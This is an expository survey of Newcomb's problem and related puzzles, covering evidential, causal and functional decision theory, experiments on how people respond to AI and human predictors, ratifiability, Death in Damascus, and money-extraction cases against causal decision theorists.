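An agent can also win against a predictor she has never heard of. A visitor might leave the thousand because her parents taught her not to take loose cash, and then find a million in the other box. She gained from her upbringing, but she was not responding to the predictor, and the same upbringing would have cost her a fortune if he had rewarded greed. People who do well in Soares's everyday cases out of honour or fairness may often be in the same position.

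### How much suspicion is enough

Now suppose the visitor starts to wonder why anyone would leave a million dollars in a box. Let *c* be her credence, or degree of belief, that a predictor filled the box according to Newcomb's rule, and let *p* be his accuracy for both acts. If there is no predictor, she thinks that the box is full with some probability *h*, whatever she does. She also thinks that her choice is no evidence about whether there is a predictor. For an EDT agent, the two acts are then worth:

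- One-boxing: *cp* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *c*)*h* × 1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: *c*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + (1 − *c*)*h* × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

The terms with *h* are the same in both lines, so how likely she thinks a full box would be without a predictor doesn't affect the comparison. The expected gain from one-boxing is *c*(2*p* − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000 dollars. With *p* = 0.99, this is positive once *c* exceeds about 0.00102, or one chance in 980. An EDT agent who is 99.8 percent sure that nobody has predicted her therefore still one-boxes, because she expects 960 dollars more than she would from taking both boxes.

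This is Lewis's accuracy threshold again, because doubt about whether there is a predictor lowers the average accuracy of whatever filled the box. For other prizes, *c* has to exceed the ratio of the small prize to the large one, divided by 2*p* − 1:

| Accuracy of the suspected predictor | Small prize is 1/1,000 of the large one | Small prize is 1/10 | Small prize is 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
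| 0.99 | 0.00102 | 0.102 | 0.340 |
| 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.5 | never |

The entries for ordinary judges of character are much higher. Suppose a consultant finishes her last project before retiring and can bill the client 100 dollars for a final hour. The client has already decided whether to pay her a bonus of 1,000 dollars, and she wonders if he decided by guessing whether she would bill for the hour. If such guesses are right 60 percent of the time, EDT recommends giving up the 100 dollars only if she thinks he more likely than not decided this way.

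The accuracy in the formula has to be the predictor's accuracy about the particular agent who is choosing. Neal points out that an agent who hears that a predictor judges 90 percent of people correctly can suspect that something unusual about her puts her in the other 10 percent. This suspicion is harder to maintain if the predictor is right 99.99 percent of the time. So an agent may be sure that a predictor exists and still have little reason to take one box.

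A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever her credence *c* that she is being predicted, because *c* affects the probability of a full box equally for both acts. An FDT agent counts towards *c* only predictors whose forecast depends on how she decides. Suppose half of her suspicion concerns a predictor who bases the forecast on nationality. To take only one box, she then needs to be twice as suspicious as an EDT agent who doesn't know her own nationality and believes it is correlated with her choice.

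### Predictors who would reward the opposite

One chance in 980 is not much, and an agent with a lively imagination could talk herself into it almost anywhere. It would be absurd if she then had to give up every small gain because somebody might have prepared a large reward for people who give it up. But she can just as easily imagine a predictor who puts the million in the box if he expects her to take *both*. Let *d* be her credence in this contrary predictor, and suppose that he is as accurate as the other one. The advantage of one-boxing is then:

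(*c* − *d*)(2*p* − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

If *c* and *d* are equal, the first term is zero and two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars, just as it would be without predictors. This holds whether her credence in each predictor is one in a million or 40 percent. If the predictors differ in accuracy or offer different prizes, she has to weigh them accordingly. No-mega played the same role as a rival to Omega in counterfactual mugging, and critics of Pascal's wager similarly bring up gods who would punish people for believing for the sake of a reward.

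So the bare possibility of a predictor gives an agent no guidance. But this holds only if the two possible predictors cancel out, and a small difference in her credences can prevent that. An EDT agent with credences of 0.5 percent in the usual predictor and 0.3 percent in the contrary one takes one box, and if she swaps the two figures she takes both. An agent with no evidence about either predictor can hardly claim to know her credences this precisely, so a difference she made up would determine whether she takes the thousand dollars. Treating the two possibilities alike seems more sensible, but that is an assumption about her beliefs that EDT itself doesn't require.

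Evidence about which choice a predictor would reward removes the symmetry. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns from the announcement that there is a predictor and which choice he rewards, and she needs to know both. The consultant may know that this client complains about consultants who charge for every hour, which makes it more likely that he would reward someone he expected to let the hour go. Or she may have heard him say that he respects people who charge what they are worth, which points the other way. If all she knows is that clients form opinions of consultants, she should send the bill.

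### Hearing about the predictor too late

Suppose the attendant tells the visitor about the predictor when she is already standing in front of the boxes. She believes him, so *c* is now close to 1. To use the formula, she needs to know whether the predictor predicted the choice she would make after being told about the prediction or the choice she would have made without being told.

If the predictor knew that the attendant would speak, and predicted her choice with that in mind, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem. The only difference is that she learned about the prediction too late to precommit.

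If he predicted what she would do if she were unaware of the prediction, he was predicting her choice in a situation that didn't arise. She knows that she would have taken both boxes in that situation, so with an accuracy of 0.99 there is only a 1 percent chance that the opaque box is full. Her actual decision is not evidence about what the box contains, because he wasn't predicting that decision, and his prediction can be correct even if she takes only one box. One-boxing has an expected value of 10,000 dollars and two-boxing 11,000, so all three theories recommend taking both.

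The attendant may not know which choice the predictor foresaw. Let *g* be her probability that it was the informed one. The other possibility adds the same amount to the expected value of both acts, as chance did before, so an EDT agent takes one box if *g* × 0.98 × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, which again requires *g* to exceed about 0.00102. An agent who also doubts whether there is a predictor can multiply *g* by *c*. With a million at stake, the product will usually exceed the threshold. But if the consultant is 70 percent sure that her client guessed, and thinks it equally likely that he did or didn't allow for her suspicions, the product is 0.35. This is below the 0.5 she needed, so she bills him.

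In everyday life, people who predict someone's response seldom allow for the possibility that the person knows about the prediction. Suppose a friend tells a team lead after a meeting that her colleague prepares his pitches by guessing how she will respond. He most likely guessed how she would respond if she didn't know this. To the extent that the news changes how she decides, her decision is no longer the one he tried to predict.

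### People who hear that an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,305 participants, of how people choose when they have a reason to believe that their choice has been predicted. In the main task, Box A always held $1, and participants could open both boxes or only Box B. Some participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would open only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Others read that a random wheel or generator had determined what was in Box B. All participants knew that the contents were already fixed, and the experimenters did not say how accurate the AI was.

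In the first study, 41 of 100 participants in the AI group opened only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 42 to 45 percent opened only Box B with the AI and 15.3 percent did without it. Across both studies, the mention of an AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39.

The program made no real predictions. In the first study it "predicted" one-boxing for everybody, so one-boxers got a bonus of 3 dollars and two-boxers got 4. In the second study, half of the AI group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which asked about the last expensive thing they had bought and how they felt about luck and regret. It ended by announcing that it knew what they would do next. The other half did not chat with the AI, and so had less reason to think that it knew anything about them. The chat made almost no difference, with 42 percent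 one-boxing after it and 45 percent without it. If people had been weighing evidence about the predictor, one would expect the chat to matter.

Naito and Shirado conclude that more than 40 percent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. This seems too high, because 15 to 26 percent of participants opened only Box B even with a random generator, when doing so loses a dollar according to all three decision theories. Mentioning an AI therefore accounts for about 15 percentage points of the one-boxing in the first study and 28 in the second.

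Some participants' explanations also have little to do with evidential reasoning. One participant did reason like an EDT agent, writing that if the AI was highly accurate, committing to Box B was the only way to get the most money. But others said that the AI would expect them to be cautious, so they did the opposite. An AI that expected caution would have predicted two-boxing, so these participants gave up a dollar to open a box they had reason to think was empty.

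Naito and Shirado also report that the shift towards one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 percent. They get these figures by assuming that the AI makes the same prediction for everyone. If it always predicts one-boxing, two-boxers receive 4 dollars and one-boxers 3, and with 42.9 percent of people one-boxing the average is 3.57. If it always predicts two-boxing, two-boxers receive 1 dollar and one-boxers nothing, and the average is 0.57. The participants who one-boxed did lose money, but only because nobody was predicting them. If a predictor had correctly predicted 80 percent of each group, the one-boxers would have earned more on average, as in the case of the two sisters.

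### Everyday stories and repeated rounds

In the third study, 303 participants read three stories with no money at stake. In one, a company had predicted whether a job candidate would go to interviews elsewhere and used the prediction to decide whether to offer her a job. She then had to accept or decline an interview with another firm. In another, a phone company had given a discount to customers it expected to use little data, and then offered a free data coupon. In the last, a freelancing platform had given priority for a well-paid task to users it expected to apply only for that task, and the participant could also apply for a badly paid one. Each participant saw one story with an AI predictor, one with a human expert and one without a prediction.

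Participants gave up the extra option in 26.7 percent of cases when an AI made the prediction, 36.6 percent when a human expert (a personnel manager with years of experience) made it, and 10.6 percent when there was no prediction. So the effect does not depend on the predictor being an AI, and it was somewhat stronger with the human expert.

Of the stories, the one about the freelancing platform fits Newcomb's problem best. The phone company predicted how much data the customer uses, not whether she would claim a coupon, and based its prediction on her age, past usage and similar facts. She knows her own usage at least as well as the company does. If that knowledge screens off her choice from the forecast, declining the coupon is no evidence that she has the discount, so an EDT agent claims the coupon. Some participants also seem to have misunderstood the timing. One applied only for the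 well-paid task because "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both", although in the story the platform had already decided.

In the fourth study, 201 participants did the box task five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. One-boxing stayed about level in the first group and fell in the second, where it earned nothing. In the last round, 30.6 percent of the second group still one-boxed, twice the rate in the random groups of the second study. Naito and Shirado conclude from this that the effect survives repeated failures of the AI. But the AI failed in this group only when someone one-boxed, so participants who always took both boxes saw no failures, and those who always one-boxed had seen only four before the last round.

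As more of this group learned to take both boxes, the AI's apparent accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although it was still making the same two fixed predictions. An observer who saw only the overall record might think the AI was learning to predict people. The participants weren't misled in this way, and their average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 57.6 percent throughout.

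### What a belief in 62 percent accuracy shows

In the second study, the experimenters asked participants to imagine playing the game 100 times, starting fresh each time, and to say how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made. The average answer was 62.1 percent without the chat and 62.9 percent with it. In the random groups, it was about 50 percent.

With prizes of 1 and 3 dollars, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy, averaged over the two acts, is above 66.7 percent. At 62 percent for both acts, two-boxing is worth 0.28 dollars more, so EDT and CDT both recommend it to a participant with average beliefs. The one-boxers were not necessarily making a mistake given their own beliefs, which may have been very different from the average. If 40 percent of the participants had put the accuracy at 80 percent and the rest at 50, the average would have been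 62, and EDT would have recommended one-boxing to only those 40 percent.

That explanation fails because it implies that one-boxers had much more faith in the AI than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado found no significant difference in faith between the two groups, with or without the chat.

The question also covered only the act each participant had chosen, while EDT's threshold applies to the average of two accuracies, one for each act. EDT can therefore recommend different acts to two people who gave the same answer. Suppose two one-boxers both say 62 percent. One thinks that the AI would also have been right 80 percent of the time if she had taken both boxes. Her average is 71 percent, and EDT recommends one-boxing. The other thinks that the AI predicts one-boxing 62 percent of the time whatever people do, so it would have been right about her as a two-boxer only 38 percent of the time.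 Her average is 50 percent, and EDT recommends taking both.

Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers differ from two-boxers in internal coherence, their term for expecting to do what one anticipates doing. Someone may believe that the AI has predicted her choice and still think that she can choose differently at the last moment. To test this, they compared models in which people usually pick the option with the higher expected value but make more mistakes when the options are close. For someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 62 percent, two-boxing has an expected value $0.28 higher by evidential reasoning and $1 higher by causal reasoning. If people reason evidentially, more of them should one-box by mistake in the AI groups than in the random groups, even though two-boxing looks better to them on average. The evidential model fitted the choices better than the causal one, and a mixture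 of the two fitted slightly better still. But each participant chose only once, so the experimenters had to estimate coherence for whole groups, and the model can't show that the individual one-boxers had more of it.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one. These participants expected roughly that level of accuracy, and their choices support Neal, though they were risking only a dollar.

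### Magical thinking and the missing predictor

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) gave 40 participants a session of Prisoners' Dilemma questions, then told them that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one final problem. They could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first held 20 points and the second held 250 or none. The researchers also told them that 92 percent of the people who had taken only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17 percent of those who had taken both. The program did not exist. Sixty-five percent of the participants took only the second box.

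Shafir and Tversky saw this as a failure to think through the possibilities. In their Prisoners' Dilemma games, some players defected when they knew whether the other player had defected or cooperated, either way, but cooperated when they didn't know. Similarly, a participant who knew whether the second box was full or empty would presumably take both boxes in either case. Shafir and Tversky called the one-boxers' reasoning "quasi-magical", meaning that people act as if their choice could influence what is in the box, although they wouldn't say that it can.

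An EDT agent would also one-box, without any appeal to magic. By the figures the participants heard, one-boxing was worth 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and two-boxing 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5. Unlike the people in Naito and Shirado's studies, these participants were given statistics that put the predictor well above the threshold, which is 0.54 for these prizes. Neal doubts that the experiment shows much either way. The stakes were around a dollar, so participants may have cared about something other than the money, and they had little time or reason to question what the experimenters told them.

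Neal also explains how an experimenter could replace the imaginary program with a working one. She would first have to lie, telling people that a predictor has a certain accuracy, and record what they choose. If she can use those records to predict people that accurately, she can truthfully make the same claim to later participants. If not, she has to start again with a lower figure, because people may choose differently when they hear that the predictor is less reliable. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. They chose the rule to fit the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new ones, but with these prizes even 60 percent accuracy would be enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices.

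### Belief that the choice affects the box

People may also one-box because they think, perhaps without noticing, that their choice causes the money to be there. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments that tried to control for this. Participants imagined a game show that offers them 1,000 dollars. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already put a million dollars in their bank account if it expected them to refuse the offer. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants refused the thousand. In the second, only 31 of 92 did.

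Three things had changed between the experiments. The second story added that the machine collects information about people before they come on the show, which makes it less likely that the machine somehow sees the future. The participants came from a different recruitment website. The second group also had to answer questions about all four possible outcomes, whereas the first group had only answered questions about those in which the machine is right. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes most of the difference in results to these questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained where their program got its information and still found a majority of one-boxers. Thinking about the machine's mistakes reminds people that their choice can't change whether the million is in the account.

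This is plausible, but since all three changes came at once, the experiments can't show which of them mattered. They also excluded about 70 percent of the people who took part, for failing attention checks or getting questions wrong about this story or another one. The results for all these studies are:

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy they heard about | Prizes | Share taking one box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
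| Shafir and Tversky | 40 | 92% for one-boxers, 83% for two-boxers | 20 and 250 points | 65% |
| Non-philosophers, first experiment | 99 | No errors in 2 million | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 84.8% |
| Non-philosophers, second experiment | 92 | No errors in 2 million | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 33.7% |
| Naito and Shirado, first study, AI group | 100 | None | $1 and $3 | 41% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study, AI groups | 301 | None | $1 and $3 | 42–45% |

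People who heard about a flawless record and $1 million, and then had to think about errors, one-boxed less often than people who heard nothing about accuracy and could win $3. Choices in these experiments depend much more on how the experimenters present the problem than on the quantities that EDT uses.

If people suspect that their choice affects what is in the box, even CDT can recommend one-boxing. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites Dilip Ninan for this point. Let *e* be an agent's credence that her choice somehow determines the box's contents. One-boxing gains her *e* × 1,000,000 dollars in expectation and costs her 1,000, so a CDT agent takes one box once *e* exceeds 0.001. A faint suspicion that she can influence the past can therefore change her choice, whereas merely suspecting that there is a predictor does not. Ninan thinks that anyone who faces the problem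 should have some small credence that they can influence the past, which would explain why one-boxing is attractive without supposing that people reason as EDT says. He adds that the option EDT favours lacks this attraction in medical cases such as the smoking lesion, although acts are evidence of their outcomes there in the same way.

The two-boxers in these experiments may not be causal theorists either. Participants also imagined waking up the next morning, unable to remember their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causal theorist who trusts the machine takes the thousand, but the next morning she should hope to learn that she refused it, because then she almost certainly has a million in the bank. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the thousand preferred to learn that they had taken it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*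 concludes that ordinary two-boxers don't distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had chosen. But they may not have believed that the machine could predict *them*. If so, refusing the thousand would not have been evidence that they had the million, and they would have taken the thousand under EDT too.

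## Deliberating in the knowledge that one has been predicted

An agent who is convinced that a machine has predicted her choice still has to make up her mind. If she follows EDT, she treats her own act as evidence of the prediction while she is still deciding whether to perform it. Some philosophers think nobody can reasonably do this. They accept that an agent can forecast what other people will do, but they think her own present choice is up to her and isn't something for her to forecast.

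### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between. Isaac Levi reached much the same conclusion, and in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) he distinguished a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is still choosing must regard every option as a serious possibility, so she can't be certain which one she will take. The strong thesis is that she should assign no probability to any individual option, although she can be certain that she will choose one of them.

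Levi argues for the strong thesis by considering bets. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, and somebody offers her a bet that pays 10 dollars if she chooses tea. She can buy the bet at any price below 10 dollars, choose tea and make a profit, so the bet is worth the full 10 dollars to her. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for something by the price she would pay for a bet on it. By that measure, the agent is already certain that she will choose tea. But then coffee is not a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it isn't an option either. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is better than another, so a theory of choice would never have a worse option to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that her betting price measures a probability of choosing tea.

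Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, objects that she can be willing to take the bet together with the tea without being willing to take it by itself. If she has any doubt that she will drink the tea, she might refuse to pay 10 dollars for a bet that can win her nothing overall. Levi answers that she can't have such doubt, because she controls both the bet and the drink. Only somebody who wasn't choosing could consider the bet by itself. His claim is also more modest than his critics suggest. He thinks an agent can have probabilities for her own options without contradicting herself, but that they play no role in deliberation and are a "useless epiphenomenon".

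Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the arguments from betting and several others. He points out that if the thesis were true, a gap would open in an agent's beliefs whenever she deliberated, which would threaten the usual definition of conditional probability. According to Vavova's reply, Hájek concludes that the thesis is implausible and that the arguments for it are all bad.

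In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the box is full given that an agent one-boxes is usually defined as the probability that she one-boxes and the box is full, divided by the probability that she one-boxes. If the second probability doesn't exist, as the strong thesis holds, an EDT agent seems unable to calculate the conditional probability she needs. But she can get it directly from the predictor's record with earlier one-boxers, without assigning a probability to her own one-boxing. Dominance reasoning doesn't require that probability either, so the arguments for one-boxing and for two-boxing are both compatible with the strong thesis.

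Spohn later defended one-boxing. According to Neal, he holds that a person makes her choice before the prediction, even if she first thinks about it afterwards, because thinking only reveals the view she already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different view.

Some philosophers hold a related thesis, that a deliberating agent should regard her present acts as evidentially independent of the past. The probability of a full box would then be the same whether she takes one box or two, so an EDT agent would take both. EDT would therefore agree with CDT however the predictor worked. Eells's defence of EDT had a similar result, but only where the agent could feel the inclination that the predictor had detected.

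Ahmed examines the arguments for independence in the last chapter of his book. According to Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?*, the best argument Ahmed finds is that, for someone deliberating, "What will I do?" is the same question as "What should I do?" A gambling addict may know that she has usually given in to temptation. Her record gives her no reason to gamble tonight, so it has no bearing on what she should do. If the two questions are the same, it has no bearing on what she will do either. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that her record is irrelevant only to the intention.

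Schwarz isn't sure about that distinction, but he also rejects the argument. He says the two questions differ at the start of deliberation, and may still differ at the end if the agent doubts that she is rational. A hypothesis about the past can also make an act more likely without being a reason for it. Supposing that a reliable predictor expected her to one-box makes it more likely that she will, but gives her no incentive to. Such evidence works in both directions, so one-boxing also makes it more likely that the predictor expected it, which is all an EDT agent needs to favour one-boxing. Schwarz favours two-boxing, but he can accept this because he thinks the evidence is not a reason to leave the thousand dollars.

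### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can ignore her expectations about her own choice, because two-boxing is dominant. Gibbard and Harper described a case in which she can't. In the version used by Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death knocks on an agent's door in Damascus and announces that he is coming for her tomorrow. He decided yesterday whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, by predicting where she would be, and he predicts perfectly. She values her life at 1,000 dollars, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1 dollar:

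| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| She flees to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

An EDT agent expects to die in either city and stays to save the dollar. An FDT agent does the same, because she treats Death's prediction as depending on her decision procedure.

A CDT agent has to estimate where Death is, and she knows that he has gone where she will go. If *s* is her probability that she will stay, it is also her probability that Death is in Damascus. The two acts are then worth:

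- Staying: (1 − *s*) × 1,000.
- Fleeing: *s* × 1,000 − 1.

CDT favours whichever city she thinks she is less likely to choose. If she is 90 percent sure that she will stay, staying is worth 100 dollars and fleeing 899. If she is 90 percent sure that she will flee, staying is worth 900 dollars and fleeing 99.

This also creates a difficulty for Levi's strong thesis. If the agent may not assign a probability to staying, she can't assign one to Death's being in Damascus, since she knows the two probabilities are equal. She then can't do the CDT calculation. Her probabilities for her own acts are therefore useful to her, at least if she follows CDT, and the causal theorists who have tried to solve the problem rely on them.

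Brian Skyrms developed this model of deliberation, and James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius applied it to cases like this one. The agent starts with some value of *s*, say 0.9, and finds that fleeing looks better. She thinks she tends to do what looks better, so she takes this result as evidence that she will flee and lowers *s*. Since Death foresaw her choice, she also becomes less confident that he is in Damascus. She then recalculates with the new probabilities. She has to adjust *s* gradually, because if she became certain of fleeing as soon as it looked better, staying would then look better, and she would switch between the two certainties forever.

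She reaches an *equilibrium* when further calculation no longer changes her beliefs. This happens when the two acts are worth the same, so that (1 − *s*) × 1,000 = *s* × 1,000 − 1, which gives *s* = 0.5005. Each act is then worth 499.50 dollars.

Theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce permits either act. Arntzenius thinks that CDT has by then settled what she should believe, but doesn't settle where she should go. Levinstein and Soares object that if she may do either, she will sometimes pay a dollar to die in Aleppo when she could have died at home for nothing. She knows that she will die wherever she goes, yet CDT values each act at almost half of what she would pay to live. A causal theorist can reply that this figure is the value of going to a city if Death's location, which she doesn't know, stays fixed while her act varies.

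### Options that still look best once chosen

An option is *ratifiable* if it is still best according to CDT when the agent is sure she will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable, but one-boxing isn't, because an agent who is sure she will one-box thinks the opaque box is probably full, and taking both boxes would then bring her another $1,000. In the Damascus case, neither city is ratifiable. Some causal theorists want to require rational choices to be ratifiable, but an agent in that case can't meet the requirement by simply choosing a city.

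She can meet it if she has a coin and Death can't predict how it will land. Suppose that the coin and travel are both free, and that Death is equally likely to be in either city if he predicts that she will toss the coin. Once she is sure that she will toss it, staying, fleeing and tossing are each worth 500 dollars. No other option is better, so tossing is ratifiable.

Ahmed asks what happens if the coin costs her 1 dollar. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he will certainly find her. If she does, she has an even chance of survival, so an EDT agent values buying the coin at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499 dollars and going to either city without it at 0. A CDT agent also values buying the coin at 499 dollars, but whatever she believes about where Death is, she values going to at least one of the cities at 500 dollars or more. She therefore doesn't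 buy the coin, and Death finds her. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin.

Her own indecision can substitute for a coin only if Death can't foresee how it will end. Schwarz distinguishes predictors who can foresee how an agent's indecision will end from those who can foresee only that she will be undecided. If Death can foresee only that she will be undecided, wavering until she finds herself on the road to Aleppo may protect her as well as a coin would.

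In another variant by Levinstein and Soares, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus for 1,001 dollars. If she survives there, she ends up a dollar worse off than if she had died in one of the cities. If she dies there, she gets a conversation with the gods worth 1,501 dollars to her, a net gain of 500. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever she goes, so EDT and FDT recommend the climb, which brings her 500 dollars. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities and gets nothing.

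### Two boxes for a dollar each

The agent in Damascus is in trouble whatever she does. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a similar case in which the agent can walk away. A seller offers two closed boxes for 1 dollar each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put 3 dollars into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the seller can predict the result of any method the buyer uses to randomize.

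A buyer finds money in her box only if the seller predicted her choice wrongly, so on average she loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 dollars. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

A CDT agent doesn't treat her own purchase as evidence of what the boxes contain. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be her probabilities that the seller expected her to buy the first and the second box, and *p*₀ her probability that the seller expected her to buy neither. These add up to 1. Each box is full unless the seller expected her to buy it:

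- The first box is full with a probability of *p*₀ + *p*₂.
- The second box is full with a probability of *p*₀ + *p*₁.

The two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × \$3 − \$1 = \$0.50, so a CDT agent buys a box.

She also knows that she will regret it. As soon as she has paid, her purchase becomes part of her evidence, and she thinks the box in her hands is probably empty. If she had been sure beforehand that she would buy the first box, the second would have looked better, as the table shows. The figures are what each box is worth to her after subtracting the price:

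| She is sure that she will | First box | Second box | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the first box | −0.25 | At least 1.25 | 0 |
| Buy the second box | At least 1.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy neither | At least 1.25 | At least 1.25 | 0 |

None of the three options is ratifiable. If she were sure she would walk away, she would think both boxes were probably full.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a sure one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind herself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, and she foresees that she will buy one. Since that purchase isn't the act she is now choosing, she treats it as evidence about the seller's prediction. She therefore expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, and she pays 20 to avoid it. She could have kept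 all her money by refusing both offers.

An EDT agent who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the trouble comes from what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

### How a causal theorist can respond

The seller needs only a slight advantage over chance, which makes it harder to object that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. Suppose she is right 55 percent of the time about which box the agent will buy, and puts 2.10 dollars into the other one. At least one box then looks worth 5 cents more than its price to a CDT agent, but buyers lose about 5 cents on average. People find it hard to be unpredictable enough to prevent this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human players and won 61 percent more often than it lost. If the agent is a deterministic computer program, a seller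 with a copy of its code can predict it perfectly.

An agent who chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict finds 3 dollars half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires her to toss it, since tossing can't be worth more than the better of the two boxes. The seller can also empty both boxes on seeing the agent take out a coin. CDT then recommends against tossing, and the agent buys a box as before.

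Neal defends CDT partly by questioning whether such cases could occur. He argues that Newcomb insurance, a related puzzle with two decisions in sequence, would require a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts. He says CDT may at first give unstable advice in that version, but reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. This reply is weaker when the predictor is a seller who can profit from guesses that are right 55 percent of the time.

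Causal theorists could instead accept the loss on Monday and compare it with precommitment to one-boxing. CDT's advice also changes over time in that case, and most decision theorists don't mind. But there the agent loses her influence over the prediction between the two decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the agent in their case loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The agent evaluates the purchase differently on Tuesday only because she is now choosing whether to make it.

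Other replies change CDT, for example by having the agent follow on Tuesday whatever policy she would have committed to on Monday. This saves her the 20 cents, but it doesn't help if the seller offers her the boxes without warning. It can also make her choice depend on trivial details. Under one version of the rule, she would one-box if she had decided whether to eat a peppermint before Newcomb's predictor examined her, because at the time of that decision she would have wanted to commit to one-boxing. Without that earlier decision, she would take both boxes.

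Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that chooses the best equilibrium, and he uses it to answer a different puzzle of Ahmed's. An agent can press a button. If a predictor expected her to press it, pressing costs her $1, and otherwise it pays her $1. Afterwards she may bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and then bets, she loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was. Ahmed argues that CDT recommends pressing and then betting to an agent who thinks the predictor probably expected her to press.

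Schwarz replies that the agent may give up this belief as she deliberates. If she becomes convinced that she won't press, she will also become convinced that the predictor foresaw this. She is then in an equilibrium where she doesn't press, takes the bet and expects to gain 50 cents. In the other apparent equilibria she expects to gain nothing or to lose 50 cents, so she should settle on the first.

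Choosing the best equilibrium doesn't help against the seller of the boxes, though. Whatever the agent believes, it expects one of the boxes to be worth at least 50 cents more than its price, so walking away is never part of an equilibrium.

The agent does better if she gives up the idea that she has exact probabilities and considers a range of them, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second one is. She then judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it. Both boxes now look like bad purchases, so she declines. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, since two-boxing is 1,000 dollars better on every probability in the range. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this as a way to keep the causal dominance principle, though the agent has to give up maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

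Lewis answers the taunt that one-boxers end up rich by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. His answer doesn't fit this case very well, because this agent can choose to keep her dollar. A causal theorist can still correctly say that whichever box the agent bought, the other was probably full, so she could have made money by buying that one instead. But she can't find the full box by following CDT, because the seller has already taken her reasoning into account.

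### Agents that learn from rewards alone

All these agents know how the predictor works. A learning program might be told nothing and have to learn from experience which actions bring reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied programs that use *value-based reinforcement learning*. Such a program estimates the reward each action brings, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

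Their main example is a self-driving car. If it drives carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest, other drivers don't know which to expect, and the car may find that careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the extra time. But once other drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut these cars off more often, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than it seemed during the trial. The rewards depend on the car's policy as well as on what it does on a given day.

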